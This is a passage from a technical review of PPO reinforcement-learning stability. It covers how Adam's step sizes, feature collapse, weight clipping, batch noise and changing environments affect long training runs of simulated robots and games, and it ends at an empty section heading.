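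Annealing the learning rate leaves the policy little ability to adapt if the environment changes late in training. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the sum of the remaining rates is a rough limit on how far the parameters can still move. If the rate falls linearly to zero, that sum is (1 − f)² of its initial value after a fraction f of the run. If the floor under the walking robot becomes icy 90 percent of the way through, 1 percent of the total is left, compared with 10 percent under a constant rate.

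A stable run with an annealed learning rate is weak evidence that PPO is stable over long training. Performance may have stopped declining only because the learning rate had become too low to change the policy much.

A KL-driven learning rate doesn't require a planned end to training, and it can recover quickly, since twelve increases take it from 0.00001 back above 0.001. *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid* (2026) used such a rate while increasing the weight of the robot's box from 4 kg to 8 kg and then 14.9 kg, with an additional run going up to 24 kg. Training directly on the heavier boxes did not produce a stable gait, which supports increasing the weight gradually but doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. The disadvantage of a KL-driven rate is that it also rises when the policy has converged, so the noise at the end of a run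 doesn't decrease as it does with annealing.

### Why Adam takes oversized steps

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). It corrects both for having started at zero, and then changes the parameter by

η · m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the clip range. With a steady gradient, m equals √v, so the parameter moves by about η, the nominal step, whether the gradient is large or small.

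At the usual settings, each step keeps 0.9 of the old m and 0.999 of the old v, so m averages roughly the last 10 gradients and v averages the squares of roughly the last 1,000. If gradients suddenly grow, m adjusts long before √v does, and the steps become too large.

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out the effect for a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then grows by a factor of k. After n steps at the new size, the step relative to its nominal size is

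(0.9ⁿ + k(1 − 0.9ⁿ)) / √(0.999ⁿ + k²(1 − 0.999ⁿ))

The table gives the values for several sizes of growth. In the last row, the earlier gradients are negligible.

| Growth in the gradient | First step | Largest step | Steps until the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 times | 1.03 | 1.27 | about 40 |
| 2 times | 1.10 | 1.88 | 35 |
| 10 times | 1.81 | 5.20 | 17 |
| Without limit | 3.16 | 6.57 | 12 |

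In the extreme case, the first step is about 3.2 times the nominal size and the twelfth is about 6.6 times. The step size stays above twice the nominal size for nearly 290 steps, which is most of an iteration in the 2017 robot experiments.

Limiting the gradient's norm, as many PPO implementations do, does not solve this problem because Adam responds to relative growth. A gradient whose norm rises from 0.001 to a limit of 0.5 has still grown 500-fold.

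A larger ε helps only when gradients are very small. Ellis and colleagues note that PPO programs commonly set it to 0.00001, while other applications use 0.00000001, although the 2017 paper does not mention this setting. If a parameter's earlier gradients were close to zero and the new one is 0.0001, the larger ε cuts the first step from 3.16 times the nominal size to 0.76 times. If the new gradient is 0.01, the first step is still 3.07 times the nominal size.

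In PPO, gradients can jump at the start of every iteration, when the learner switches to a new batch with new advantages and critic targets. Ellis and colleagues measured this on Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. With ordinary Adam, the gradient's length rose by about 29 percent after each switch, then fell below its starting value. By the formula, a lasting increase of that size would make steps at most 27 percent too large.

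Typical jumps in that game were therefore far from the extreme case. But 29 percent is an average over many batches and describes the gradient as a whole. Adam scales each parameter separately, so a few parameters could still have taken much larger steps, especially if they had received almost no gradient for a long time.

### Equal decay rates and policy collapse

If the two decay rates are equal, the step can never exceed its nominal size. This is because m is a weighted average of past gradients, √v is their root mean square with the same weights, and an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. When gradients suddenly grow, the steps start out smaller than usual. With both rates at 0.99 and negligible earlier gradients, the first step after the increase is a tenth of the nominal size.

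Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed this change in *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), after finding that PPO's performance can collapse when training runs longer than the method was tuned for. They traced the problem to Adam, which can change weights suddenly when the data keeps changing.

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced the collapse. With PPO's default settings and Adam, returns fell gradually over long training on several simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, but not on others. The KL divergence between successive policies rose during training despite the clipped loss. Keeping every network weight within a fixed range limited the KL divergence, and returns continued to improve.

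This is good evidence that the restraint on each update can weaken during a long run. It is less clear that the larger updates caused the decline, because limiting the weights changes more than the size of the updates. A KL-driven learning rate would have responded to the rising KL divergence, so testing one on the same tasks would help settle the question.

Equal decay rates do not reliably prevent collapse. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) trained PPO on a racing game, where it reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps but became unstable after 600,000. With both decay rates set to 0.99, PPO learned faster, scoring 700 in under 100,000 steps, but it also collapsed quickly. The researchers suspected that the decay rates needed more tuning. This result comes from one project on one game, so it does not show how often such collapses happen.

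A side effect of the setting may have contributed. Raising the decay rate of m from 0.9 to 0.99 makes Adam average gradients over many more steps. After a steady gradient drops to zero, the parameter moves about 200 more nominal steps in total, compared with about nine at the usual settings, because √v now shrinks along with m and keeps the steps large. This can push the ratios of clipped samples much further out of range. The real effect is usually smaller because other samples still supply some gradient.

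*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes PPO's loss theoretically and concludes that lowering the learning rate should lessen the eventual collapse but not eliminate it, because smaller steps do not directly address the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply it curves. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), which also tested changes to Adam, connects the collapse with deterioration of the network's internal features.

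### Resetting Adam's step counter

Ellis and colleagues proposed a different change, called Adam-Rel. Adam counts its steps from the start of training and uses the count to correct m and v for having started at zero. This correction is large at first and then fades. Adam-Rel resets the count to zero whenever PPO collects a new batch but keeps m and v, so the correction becomes large again.

If the new gradients are far larger than the old ones, the old averages are negligible, as at the start of training, so the correction is right and the step has its nominal size. If the gradients have not changed, the correction makes the steps too small. The first step after a reset is 32 percent of the nominal size, the twelfth is 15 percent, and later steps slowly grow again. The average over the 16 steps that Ellis and colleagues describe as common for PPO is about 18 percent.

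Adam-Rel prevents oversized steps and also lowers the effective learning rate within each batch. Ellis and colleagues suggest that both effects help. The jumps they measured were mild, so the lower learning rate probably accounts for much of the benefit.

"Adam on Local Time" compares Adam-Rel, which resets Adam's step counter at every batch, with ordinary Adam, Adam with equal decay rates, and a full reset that also erases the running averages m and v. The Atari experiments trained PPO for 40 million frames on 55 games, with ten runs per game for each method except equal decay rates, which had three. Adam-Rel beat Adam on 33 of the 55 games, and the gains were concentrated in games where PPO already did well. At the 75th percentile of scores, Adam-Rel reached 338 percent of human performance and Adam reached 220 percent, while the two were similar in the lower half.

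On Craftax-Classic, with a billion steps and eight runs per method, agents trained with Adam-Rel unlocked about as many achievements as those trained with Adam. They scored clearly higher on a measure that gives more weight to the hardest achievements, such as collecting diamonds, which agents learn late in training.

Equal decay rates did not improve on ordinary Adam on either benchmark. The full reset performed much worse on both, so the information in m and v seems to be useful even after the data has changed. This is evidence against the idea that outdated averages are the main problem and that erasing them would fix it.

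These results are compatible with those of Dohare and colleagues, who wanted to prevent collapse in unusually long runs. Ellis and colleagues trained for standard lengths, aimed for higher scores and left continuous control, which includes simulated robots, to future work. Adam-Rel may therefore improve ordinary training without stopping the decline seen on MuJoCo robots.

*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaces Adam with OPEN, a small neural network that calculates each parameter's update. Its inputs include the gradient and the progress through both the current batch and the whole run, so it can learn a schedule on both timescales. It also receives a measure of how inactive each neuron has become, and it can add random noise to the policy's parameters to encourage exploration. An evolutionary search trained the network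 to maximize the final return of PPO agents.

OPEN matched or beat standard optimizers on the environments it was trained for, and it carried over to Craftax-Classic and small grid worlds better than Adam did. But Goldie and colleagues trained the optimizer with only one random seed because of the compute required. Like linear annealing, OPEN also needs a known run length, which it uses to calculate its progress input. If the optimizer has learned to take small steps near the end of a run, it could adapt slowly to a change in the environment at that stage.

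## Collapse and plateaus over long training in an unchanged environment

The physics and rewards stayed the same throughout the long runs in which the simulated robots' returns fell, so every change in the training data came from the robots' own learning. Researchers have two main explanations for why PPO fails under this kind of shift. One is that the network's features deteriorate until clipping no longer restrains the policy and the network can no longer learn. The other is that the features stay intact but each update is too large given the noise in its batch, so the policy keeps changing without improving.

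### How the features deteriorate

A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which the final layer turns into action probabilities. Each neuron in that layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and applies a fixed function to it. A ReLU neuron replaces negative values with zero, and a tanh neuron maps every value to between −1 and 1.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla and colleagues tracked these features while training PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid). The Atari runs lasted 100 million frames and the robot runs 5 million steps, with five random seeds per setting. They kept the learning rate constant so that annealing could not hide a late decline. They used 4, 6 or 8 epochs per batch on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 on the robots, because extra epochs fit the network more closely to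 data that will soon be out of date.

One of their measures, the feature rank, counts how many independent directions the features use. To compute it, they run the network on many states and put the features in a matrix, with one row per state and one column per neuron. If s₁, s₂, …, s_D are the matrix's singular values from largest to smallest, the feature rank is the smallest k for which

(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + … + s_D²) > 0.99

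D is the number of neurons in the layer, 512 on Atari and 64 on the robots. If the squared singular values were 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, the rank would be 3, because the two largest cover 98 percent of the total and the three largest 99.5 percent. A network with a very low rank represents different states in almost the same way, so it has trouble choosing different actions in them.

Capacity loss measures plasticity more directly. Researchers train a saved copy of the network to imitate a randomly initialized network on a fixed set of states. The capacity loss is the error that remains after a fixed amount of training. Since the random target has nothing to do with the game, a rising capacity loss means the network has become worse at learning in general.

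The pre-activations grew on every game and every robot. The policy's feature rank eventually fell on five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings, which tested each of the four robots with ReLU and with tanh. Capacity loss rose for both the policy and the critic, and it rose sharply for the policy around the time its rank collapsed. Returns collapsed on three of the games and three of the robots. More epochs made the collapse happen earlier, but it also happened with PPO's standard four epochs on Atari. On the game Phoenix, it appeared when Moalla and colleagues extended the runs to 200 million steps.

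On Atari, the collapsed policies were close to random, unlike the nearly deterministic policies that result from overcommitment. They had high entropy and gave the same action distribution in every state. Every ReLU neuron in the feature layer output zero, so the distribution depended only on the final layer's constant bias terms. On Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so the critic did not drive the collapse. On Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, the critic's rank collapsed before the policy's.

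None of these agents recovered, because a dead ReLU neuron has a negative pre-activation and so passes no gradient back to its weights. If every neuron in the layer is dead in every state the agent visits, PPO can change only the output biases, which are the same for all states. It can make an action more or less likely in all states at once, but it cannot relearn in which states to take it.

### Why poor features defeat clipping

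Clipping stops a sample's own gradient, but gradients from other samples can still change its ratio. When a gradient step on state x changes the final layer's weights, the action scores in state y change in proportion to the inner product of the two states' feature vectors. If the vectors are perpendicular, the step has no effect on y. As the rank of the features falls, the vectors point in more similar directions, and a step on one state changes the policy in many others.

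Moalla and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which only one feature is left. Suppose it equals 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and the policy chooses between actions A and B. The probability of A in state s is

π(A|s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d·φ(s)))

φ(s) is the feature, and d is the difference between the final layer's weights for A and B. At d = 0, both probabilities are 0.5. If A has a positive advantage in both states and the clip range is 0.2, training raises d as follows.

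| d | Probability in x | Ratio in x | Probability in y | Ratio in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.135 | 0.534 | 1.07 | 0.600 | 1.20 |
| 0.405 | 0.600 | 1.20 | 0.771 | 1.54 |

The ratio in state y reaches its limit when d is 0.135, and the gradient from y becomes zero. The ratio in state x is only 1.07 at that point, so the gradient from x keeps raising d until the ratio in x is 1.2. By then the ratio in y is about 1.54.

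The overshoot can be much worse when the ratios fall. If A has a negative advantage in both states, its ratio stops at 0.8 in state x and ends at about 0.46 in state y. If the feature in state y were 10, the ratio there would end at about 0.03.

If the feature is 1 in x and −1 in y, the probabilities of A in the two states always add up to 1. Making A more likely in one state makes it less likely in the other, so no update can improve the policy in both. Clipping cannot help here, because the network can no longer represent the better policy.

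The measurements on full-sized networks fit this account only near the collapse. When the features were very poor, which on Atari meant a single-digit rank, the average ratio among samples below the lower clipping limit fell far below it. On the robots, ratios headed towards zero and infinity before the collapse, and Moalla and colleagues had to cap them at 10⁻¹² and 10¹² to plot them. When the features were still rich, they found no significant relation between feature quality and the ratios. Poor features therefore don't explain why many ratios are out of range in ordinary, successful runs.

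Reducing the clip range ε does not reliably protect against collapse. In experiments with different values of ε, smaller values did not consistently make the collapse happen earlier or later.

### Protecting the features

The same researchers propose Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which adds a penalty to PPO's loss for changing the features too much in one update. For each state in the batch, the penalty is the squared distance between the current network's pre-activations and those of the behaviour policy. PFO uses pre-activations because a dead neuron's output gives no gradient.

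On the games Phoenix and NameThisGame, no run with PFO collapsed. Each result covers 15 runs, five for each number of epochs. With PFO, the pre-activations were smaller, the feature rank was higher, fewer neurons were dead, and the ratios stayed closer to the clip range. Moalla and colleagues set the penalty's weight, without tuning it, to the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as the clipped objective.

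This is good evidence that feature changes contribute to the collapse, but it does not isolate their effect. Limiting changes in pre-activations also limits changes in the action probabilities, so some of the benefit may come from smaller policy updates. Like PPO's other safeguards, PFO compares the network only with its most recent version, so small changes can still add up over a long run.

Sharing layers between the policy and the critic had mixed results. The main experiments used separate networks. When the two networks shared everything except their output layers, agents did better on Phoenix and NameThisGame but collapsed on Gravitar. The likely reason is that the critic has little to learn when rewards are rare, so its features, which the policy shares, deteriorate. To test this, the researchers randomly hid 90 percent of the rewards on Phoenix, and sharing layers then hurt performance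 on a game where it had helped. This is convincing because only the rewards changed.

Changes to Adam helped less. Moalla and colleagues tried resetting Adam's running averages at every new batch and, separately, setting its decay rates equal, as Dohare and colleagues had proposed to counter collapse. On Atari, both changes slowed the growth of the pre-activations and raised the feature rank, and they sometimes improved returns. Neither prevented the collapse, and both did badly on Gravitar.

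These networks were all fairly small and had no normalization layers. Such layers rescale the values inside a network, which would directly limit large pre-activations, so the collapse may be less common in networks that have them.

### Limiting the weights

Pre-activations can grow because the weights grow. To limit this, *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed et al.) moves any weight outside the range [−κs, κs] to the nearest end of that range after each optimizer step. The value s is the largest size a weight can have at the start of training, typically 1/√n for a neuron with n inputs. The paper sets κ to 3 for most of the robots and to 5 for Ant. For a neuron with 64 inputs, κ = 3 keeps every weight between −0.375 and 0.375.

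The results for each robot are averaged over 30 runs, far more than most PPO experiments use, so the decline under ordinary Adam and the improvement with weight clipping are unlikely to be due to chance. But the reported results cover only the robots on which PPO collapsed, so they don't establish how common the problem is, or whether weight clipping hurts performance where there is no collapse.

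KL divergence rose during the decline even though the learning rate was falling linearly towards zero, so a given learning rate was evidently producing larger and larger changes in the policy. Weight clipping prevented this rise in KL divergence.

The paper gives the KL estimator as (1 − r) − log r, which reverses the sign of the first term in k3, (r − 1) − log r. Both formulas average to the true KL divergence, but the printed version can be negative and is about twice as noisy as k1 for small policy changes. Elsayed and colleagues used CleanRL's code, which computes k3, so the printed formula is probably a misprint that didn't affect their results.

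Weight clipping also reduced the share of saturated tanh neurons, those with outputs above 0.95 or below -0.95. The slope of tanh there is less than a tenth of its maximum, so little gradient passes through. Saturation is thus a milder counterpart of the dead ReLU neurons on Atari. On Ant, where the limit was looser, weight clipping had less effect on saturation and the overall size of the weights, but it still greatly reduced the KL divergence. A few very large weights may therefore cause much of the damage.

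Weight clipping has only a weak theoretical guarantee. Elsayed and colleagues prove that limiting the weights also limits how strongly a network's outputs respond to its inputs, and how much one update can change those outputs. But for a robot with 17 sensor readings, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, 6 motors and κ = 3, their formula allows the outputs to change by about 2,500 times as much as the inputs. That limit is far too loose to protect the policy in any single update, so the case for weight clipping depends on the experiments.

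### Updates too large for the noise

A healthy network can also stop improving. Each batch is a random sample, so part of every update follows noise. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman and colleagues treat a whole PPO iteration as one step of a noisy optimizer. The step size is how far the policy moves between batches. The noise is the mismatch between policy changes that improve the surrogate objective on the current batch and those that improve the true return.

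They compare PPO with a simple problem, in which gradient descent moves a point in 50 dimensions toward the origin using noisy gradients. Each step brings the point closer but also adds noise, and the two effects eventually balance. With their noise level and a step size of η, the average squared distance from the origin settles at 9η/(4(1 − η)). The point therefore ends up about 0.5 away with η = 0.1 and about 0.15 away with η = 0.01. Once the distance has settled, reducing η brings the point closer, but taking more steps with the same η doesn't.

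If PPO's plateaus have the same cause, moving the policy less per batch or collecting more data should fix them. To test this, Beukman and colleagues used a version of PPO that let them change the policy's step size without changing how data is collected.

### The decoupled objective

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, point out that the old policy has two jobs in PPO. Its probabilities correct for the fact that another policy chose the actions, and only the behaviour policy can do this correctly. The old policy is also the reference from which clipping measures change, and any recent policy can do that job. They call this reference the proximal policy. Their decoupled objective for one sample is

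(π_prox / π_behaviour) · min( r_prox · A, clip(r_prox, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with r_prox = π_new / π_prox

If the proximal policy is the behaviour policy, the first factor is 1 and the objective is the ordinary clipped one. Without clipping, π_prox cancels out, leaving r · A.

They tested the idea on 16 video games from the Procgen benchmark by storing each batch before training on it. With the ordinary objective, a delay of even one iteration reduced performance, whether the old policy in the formula was the behaviour policy or the most recent one. With the decoupled objective and a recent proximal policy, performance fell little until the data was about eight iterations old (more than 500,000 environment steps).

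Hilton and colleagues conclude that PPO works by controlling how fast the policy changes, and that distance from the behaviour policy does not matter in itself. This departs from the usual justification based on the TRPO bound, and they acknowledge that it conflicts with experiments in the TRPO paper. It also helps explain why PPO's safeguards cannot prevent a long decline, since they limit how fast the policy changes but not whether it gets better or worse.

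In their algorithm, PPO-EWMA, the proximal policy's parameters are a moving average of the current policy's parameters. After each gradient step, the program updates them as follows:

θ_prox ← β · θ_prox + (1 − β) · θ

The average age of the parameters in this mixture is 1/(1 − β) − 1 gradient steps, so β = 1024/1025 gives an age of 1,024. An older reference restrains the policy more, because the policy must move more slowly to stay close to where it was 1,000 steps ago than to where it was 10 steps ago. PPO-EWMA did slightly better than PPO on all eight Procgen games not used for tuning, but used about 30 percent more computation, not counting the simulation.

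### Plateaus that a stronger restraint undoes

Beukman and colleagues trained a single policy to control 512 different two-dimensional robots. By default, each batch held 524,288 samples and each iteration took 256 gradient steps, so the reference policy in standard PPO would be about 128 steps old on average. With PPO-EWMA and a reference only 8 steps old, performance levelled off early, even though the gradients and policy updates remained large.

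When agents saved during the plateau continued training with an older reference policy, they started improving again immediately and eventually did as well as agents that had trained with the older reference from the start. Good agents fell to the lower plateau when they were switched to a newer reference. The same network could reach either level depending on the age of the reference, which rules out permanent damage as the cause of these plateaus.

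On these robots, tuning the learning rate could not replace restraining the policy updates. When the reference policy was 8 steps old, performance was much worse than with a well-chosen age at every learning rate tested, with or without annealing. The best learning rate was roughly the same for every age. However, a lower learning rate did avoid the plateau in the experiment with 8,192 parallel environments.

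A wide clip range also caused early plateaus. Adjusting either the clip range or the age of the reference policy could largely make up for a change in the other. PPO even learned with a clip range of zero when it trained for many epochs on each batch, which Beukman and colleagues attribute to momentum and to steps that overshoot the limit.

Beukman and colleagues also varied the noise by changing the number of parallel environments, and therefore the batch size. Larger batches made weak restraint much less harmful. They compared agents after equal numbers of policy updates, so agents with larger batches had seen more data, which was the quantity they wanted to vary.

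The data-to-divergence ratio combines step size and noise by dividing the number of samples in a batch by the KL divergence of the update. For example, a batch of 524,288 samples and a KL divergence of 0.01 give a ratio of about 52 million. Agents plateaued early when the ratio was too low, and learned too slowly to finish within the training budget when it was too high. The best ratio rose with the length of training, so settings tuned on short runs tend to change the policy too much in each update for long runs.

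Outer-PPO, a method from Tan and colleagues, changes the step size of a whole iteration differently. It runs an ordinary PPO iteration and then multiplies the total change in the parameters by a constant, where a constant of 1 gives standard PPO. Tan and colleagues tested it on 14 tasks with 64 seeds each. Choosing the constant separately for each task raised scores by 5 to 10 percent on two groups of tasks, but not on the third, a set of simplified Atari games. The best constants ranged from 0.5 to 2.3, so some tasks did best with steps more than twice as large as PPO's. The benefit of larger steps here is compatible with the results on plateaus, because these runs lasted only 10 million steps and annealed the learning rate. A constant below 1 might postpone a plateau in much longer runs, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

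### A million parallel environments

Adding parallel environments raises the data-to-divergence ratio in two ways. Each batch has more data, which reduces noise, and the reference policy stays fixed for longer, so the policy changes more slowly relative to the data it collects. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and taking more gradient steps per batch. On difficult robot-hand tasks with 24,576 environments, they changed only the minibatch size, from 98,304 back to the simulator's usual 16,384. PPO did much better, and the gap between it and an earlier method narrowed, so most of that method's advantage may have come from the minibatch size.

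Their largest experiment used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator that generates a huge variety of tasks. Performance with the standard 2,048 environments levelled off within ten billion steps and later began to fall, but with 1,048,576 environments on 128 graphics cards it kept improving up to a trillion steps. To save time, they departed from their own recipe by using larger minibatches with a higher learning rate. The large run also searched through more candidate tasks, but a separate test showed that this alone did not prevent the plateau.

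The trillion-step run had only about 3,700 iterations of policy updates, because each iteration collected about 268 million samples. The standard run took about 19,000 iterations to reach ten billion steps. The experiment therefore shows that PPO can keep improving over a very large amount of data, but it is weak evidence that PPO stays stable over many policy updates.

Kinetix also wasn't strictly an unchanged environment, because the training program kept selecting tasks that the agent solved about half the time. The 512 robots, whose tasks stayed the same, are clearer evidence that noisy updates alone can cause a plateau.

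### Telling the two explanations apart

The most informative test is to continue training a saved agent with a stronger restraint or more data per batch. The agent should start improving quickly if noise was holding it back, as the agents on the 512 robots did, but it cannot do so if its feature layer is dead, because no gradient reaches that layer however large the batch is.

A few measurements can help identify the cause before anyone runs this test. On a plateau caused by noise, returns are flat while gradients and policy updates stay large. After a feature collapse, feature rank is very low, capacity loss is high, and the policy hardly changes from one batch to the next. Just before the collapse, large policy changes are common in both cases, so a high KL divergence or many out-of-range ratios cannot identify the cause. Feature rank and capacity loss are more useful at that stage.

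Varying the number of epochs doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, since too many epochs would do harm under both. Varying the clip range helps more, because a narrower range delayed the plateaus on the 512 robots but had no consistent effect on when the features collapsed.

The million-environment run took about 30 million gradient steps without feature collapse, while the standard-length runs in *No Representation, No Trust* took between about 0.5 and 1.6 million. Taking many gradient steps therefore does not inevitably cause feature collapse. However, the tasks and networks were very different, and the variety of tasks in Kinetix may itself have prevented collapse.

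Both problems may occur in the same run. On the robots that Elsayed and colleagues studied, the growing weights and saturated neurons suggest that features deteriorated, but the policy's steps also became larger over time. A run could therefore start with steps small enough for its batches and end with steps that are too large, even with the same settings. Neither group reported experiments that would test whether the problems occur together, such as training with much larger batches on the games where features collapsed, or measuring feature rank on the plateaus that ended when policy updates were restrained more strongly.

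For continuous actions, *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* identifies another possible cause by linking loss of plasticity to the standard deviation of the policy's normal distribution. When the distribution narrows, the log-probability of an action curves more sharply as the mean changes, and the same shift in the mean produces a larger KL divergence. Narrowing could therefore have contributed to the rising KL divergence when Elsayed and colleagues trained robots, but they did not report the standard deviations needed to check this.

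## When the environment or task changes

When the floor under the walking robot turns to ice, the robot's return can drop before PPO updates the policy at all. PPO's limits on policy updates can't prevent this drop, and in principle they can slow the recovery. In experiments so far, however, most of PPO's failures on changing tasks have had causes other than the policy changing too slowly.

### Two parts of a fall in return

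Let J be the expected return in the old environment and J′ the expected return in the new one. The change in return across the shift has two parts:

J′(π_new) − J(π_old) = [J′(π_old) − J(π_old)] + [J′(π_new) − J′(π_old)]

The first bracket is the return lost when the environment changes and the policy is held fixed. The second is the gain or loss from updating the policy in the new environment. Suppose a robot's gait gets a return of 3,000 on the dry floor and 800 on ice, and further training raises the return on ice to 2,000. The return falls by 2,200 when the floor changes and rises by 1,200 with training, for a net loss of 1,000.

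Clipping, KL penalties and early stopping limit only changes in the policy. They compare the action probabilities of two policies, which depend on the network's parameters and the state, not on what the floor is like. When the environment first shifts, the policy has not yet changed, so every probability ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero. For example, reversing the sign of every reward would turn a return of 3,000 into −3,000 while the KL divergence stayed at zero.

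Logging KL divergence does not reveal an environment shift. The critic's prediction error is a better signal because it rises as soon as returns stop matching the values the critic learned.

That error also affects the first updates after the shift. At most one batch mixes data from both environments, but the critic carries over. Suppose it overestimates every state by 100. At γ = 0.99, the one-step error is too low by 1 at each step that doesn't end the episode, which does little harm if the program subtracts the mean advantage. When the robot falls and the episode ends, there is no next-state value to offset the overestimate, so the error is too low by the full 100. Actions shortly before a fall then look much worse than they were. The safeguards limit how far the policy moves on these advantages, but they don't correct the advantages themselves.

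### How much a limit on each update slows recovery

On ice, the robot may need an action that it almost never took before. With every ratio capped at 1.2, raising that action's probability from 0.01 to 0.50 would take 22 iterations, as in the earlier example, or about 45,000 environment steps at 2,048 steps per batch. With a cap of 1.05, it would take at least 81 iterations, or about 166,000 steps.

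The delay matters more when the environment changes often. If it changes every two million steps, the delay takes up only about 8 percent of each period, even under the tighter cap. If it changes every 20 iterations, the action's probability can reach at most 0.38 under the cap of 1.2 and 0.027 under the cap of 1.05, so the policy doesn't catch up before the next change.

PPO's actual clipping is looser than such a cap and limits only the ratios of sampled actions, so the policy can shift to a better action faster. Suppose the policy takes its old action with probability 0.99 and the better one with probability 0.01. If the old action has a negative advantage, updates on its samples can lower its probability to 0.79 in one iteration without passing the lower limit. The better action's probability then rises to 0.21, and it passes 0.50 after four such iterations. These updates are weak at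 first, though, because the policy takes the old action 99 percent of the time, so that action's expected return is close to the policy's average and its advantage is close to zero.

For continuous actions, a KL limit becomes more restrictive as the policy becomes less random. If the ice requires a torque three standard deviations from the old mean, a policy with a KL limit of 0.015 per update needs at least 18 updates to move its mean there. If the standard deviation is a tenth as large, the same torque is 30 standard deviations away, and the move takes at least 174 updates.

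The learning rate may have to fall as well. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, as the standard deviation σ of the policy's actions shrinks, the gradient of PPO's loss grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the loss's sharpness at least in proportion to 1/σ². Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, so a safe rate has to fall with σ², to a hundredth of its original value if σ falls to a tenth. A policy that has narrowed over a long run is therefore slow to adapt even if its network can still learn well. This fits earlier work they cite, in which a stronger bonus for randomness improved adaptation to new tasks.

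### Starpilot levels in sequence

Most studies of PPO on changing tasks keep its safeguards fixed, so they can show that clipping is not enough, but not whether it helps or hurts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the safeguards in *Local Guidance, Global Impact*.

One experiment tested PPO on Starpilot, a shooting game from the Procgen benchmark, using levels of increasing difficulty. A new network could learn each level when trained on it alone, so none of the levels was too hard for PPO. When one network trained on the levels in order, it learned the first just as quickly, but its performance collapsed after the switch to later levels.

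Liu and colleagues tried a wider clip range and one that grew during training, and PPO collapsed with both. This suggests that the collapse did not happen because clipping kept the policy too close to its old behaviour. They also tried shrinking the network's weights and adding noise, a remedy for loss of plasticity. This improved performance on the first level, but the policy still collapsed later.

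Measurements from the failing runs are also evidence against the speed argument. Before the collapse, gradients were still large and the ratios fluctuated rapidly. After the switch, each updated policy was far from the policy that had collected its data, but these large changes did not improve performance.

PPO with either of two penalties on policy change did better than standard PPO on a sequence of ten Starpilot levels. One penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the KL formula. The other uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of r − 1.

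Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO's updates point in poor directions. For a small parameter change Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of parameter change alters the action probabilities. If g is the gradient of the surrogate objective and λ the weight of the penalty, the best step is

Δ = F⁻¹g / λ

The KL penalty shortens steps in directions where the policy is sensitive to parameter changes and allows longer steps elsewhere. Clipping has no comparable effect on the direction of a step.

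These results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that each update may have moved the policy too far and the penalties may have helped by limiting the change. A narrower clip range, a lower learning rate or early stopping would test this, but the clipping experiments only tried looser limits. They are good evidence that clipping was not too tight on Starpilot, but much weaker evidence that the direction of the updates was the problem.

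### A penalty that fades at large ratios

The reverse KL and chi-squared penalties both pull harder the further the policy moves. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a drawback when a new task calls for very different behaviour. Their method, Gaussian Trust Region Policy Optimization (GTR), keeps PPO's clipped loss and adds a penalty that levels off. For a ratio r, the three penalties are:

- reverse KL: r · log r − r + 1
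- chi-squared: (r − 1)² / 2
- Gaussian: (1 − e^(−(r − 1)²)) / 2

The slope of each penalty gives the strength of its pull back towards the old policy, before any weighting.

| Ratio | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 4.00 | almost 0 |

The three are nearly the same at the usual clipping limit. The Gaussian pull is strongest at a ratio of about 1.7 and is almost zero by 3.

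In the robot and game experiments, the penalty's weight is |A|/ε, where A is the advantage and ε is the clip range. With an advantage of 1 and ε at 0.2, the weight is 5. At a ratio of 1.2, the penalty's pull is then 0.96, almost equal to the surrogate's push of 1. Just above 1.2, the clipped loss stops pushing, so the penalty draws the ratio back, much as rollback does in Truly PPO.

The argument that GTR lets a large advantage carry the policy to new behaviour seems inconsistent with this formula. GTR keeps the clipping, so once a sample's ratio exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it higher. Only momentum and other samples' gradients can raise the ratio to 3 or 5, and the Gaussian penalty merely stops resisting them. The policy can still change a lot over many iterations, but this is also true of ordinary PPO.

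GTR also changes the reference policy. It saves a snapshot of the policy at each epoch and averages the penalties against all the snapshots, weighting each penalty by its snapshot's ratio to the behaviour policy. Later snapshots are closer to the current policy, so they restrict it less. On the 512 two-dimensional robots, a more recent reference policy caused early plateaus, but that policy was also used as the reference for clipping. GTR still clips relative to the behaviour policy.

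### GTR's results and the KL ablation

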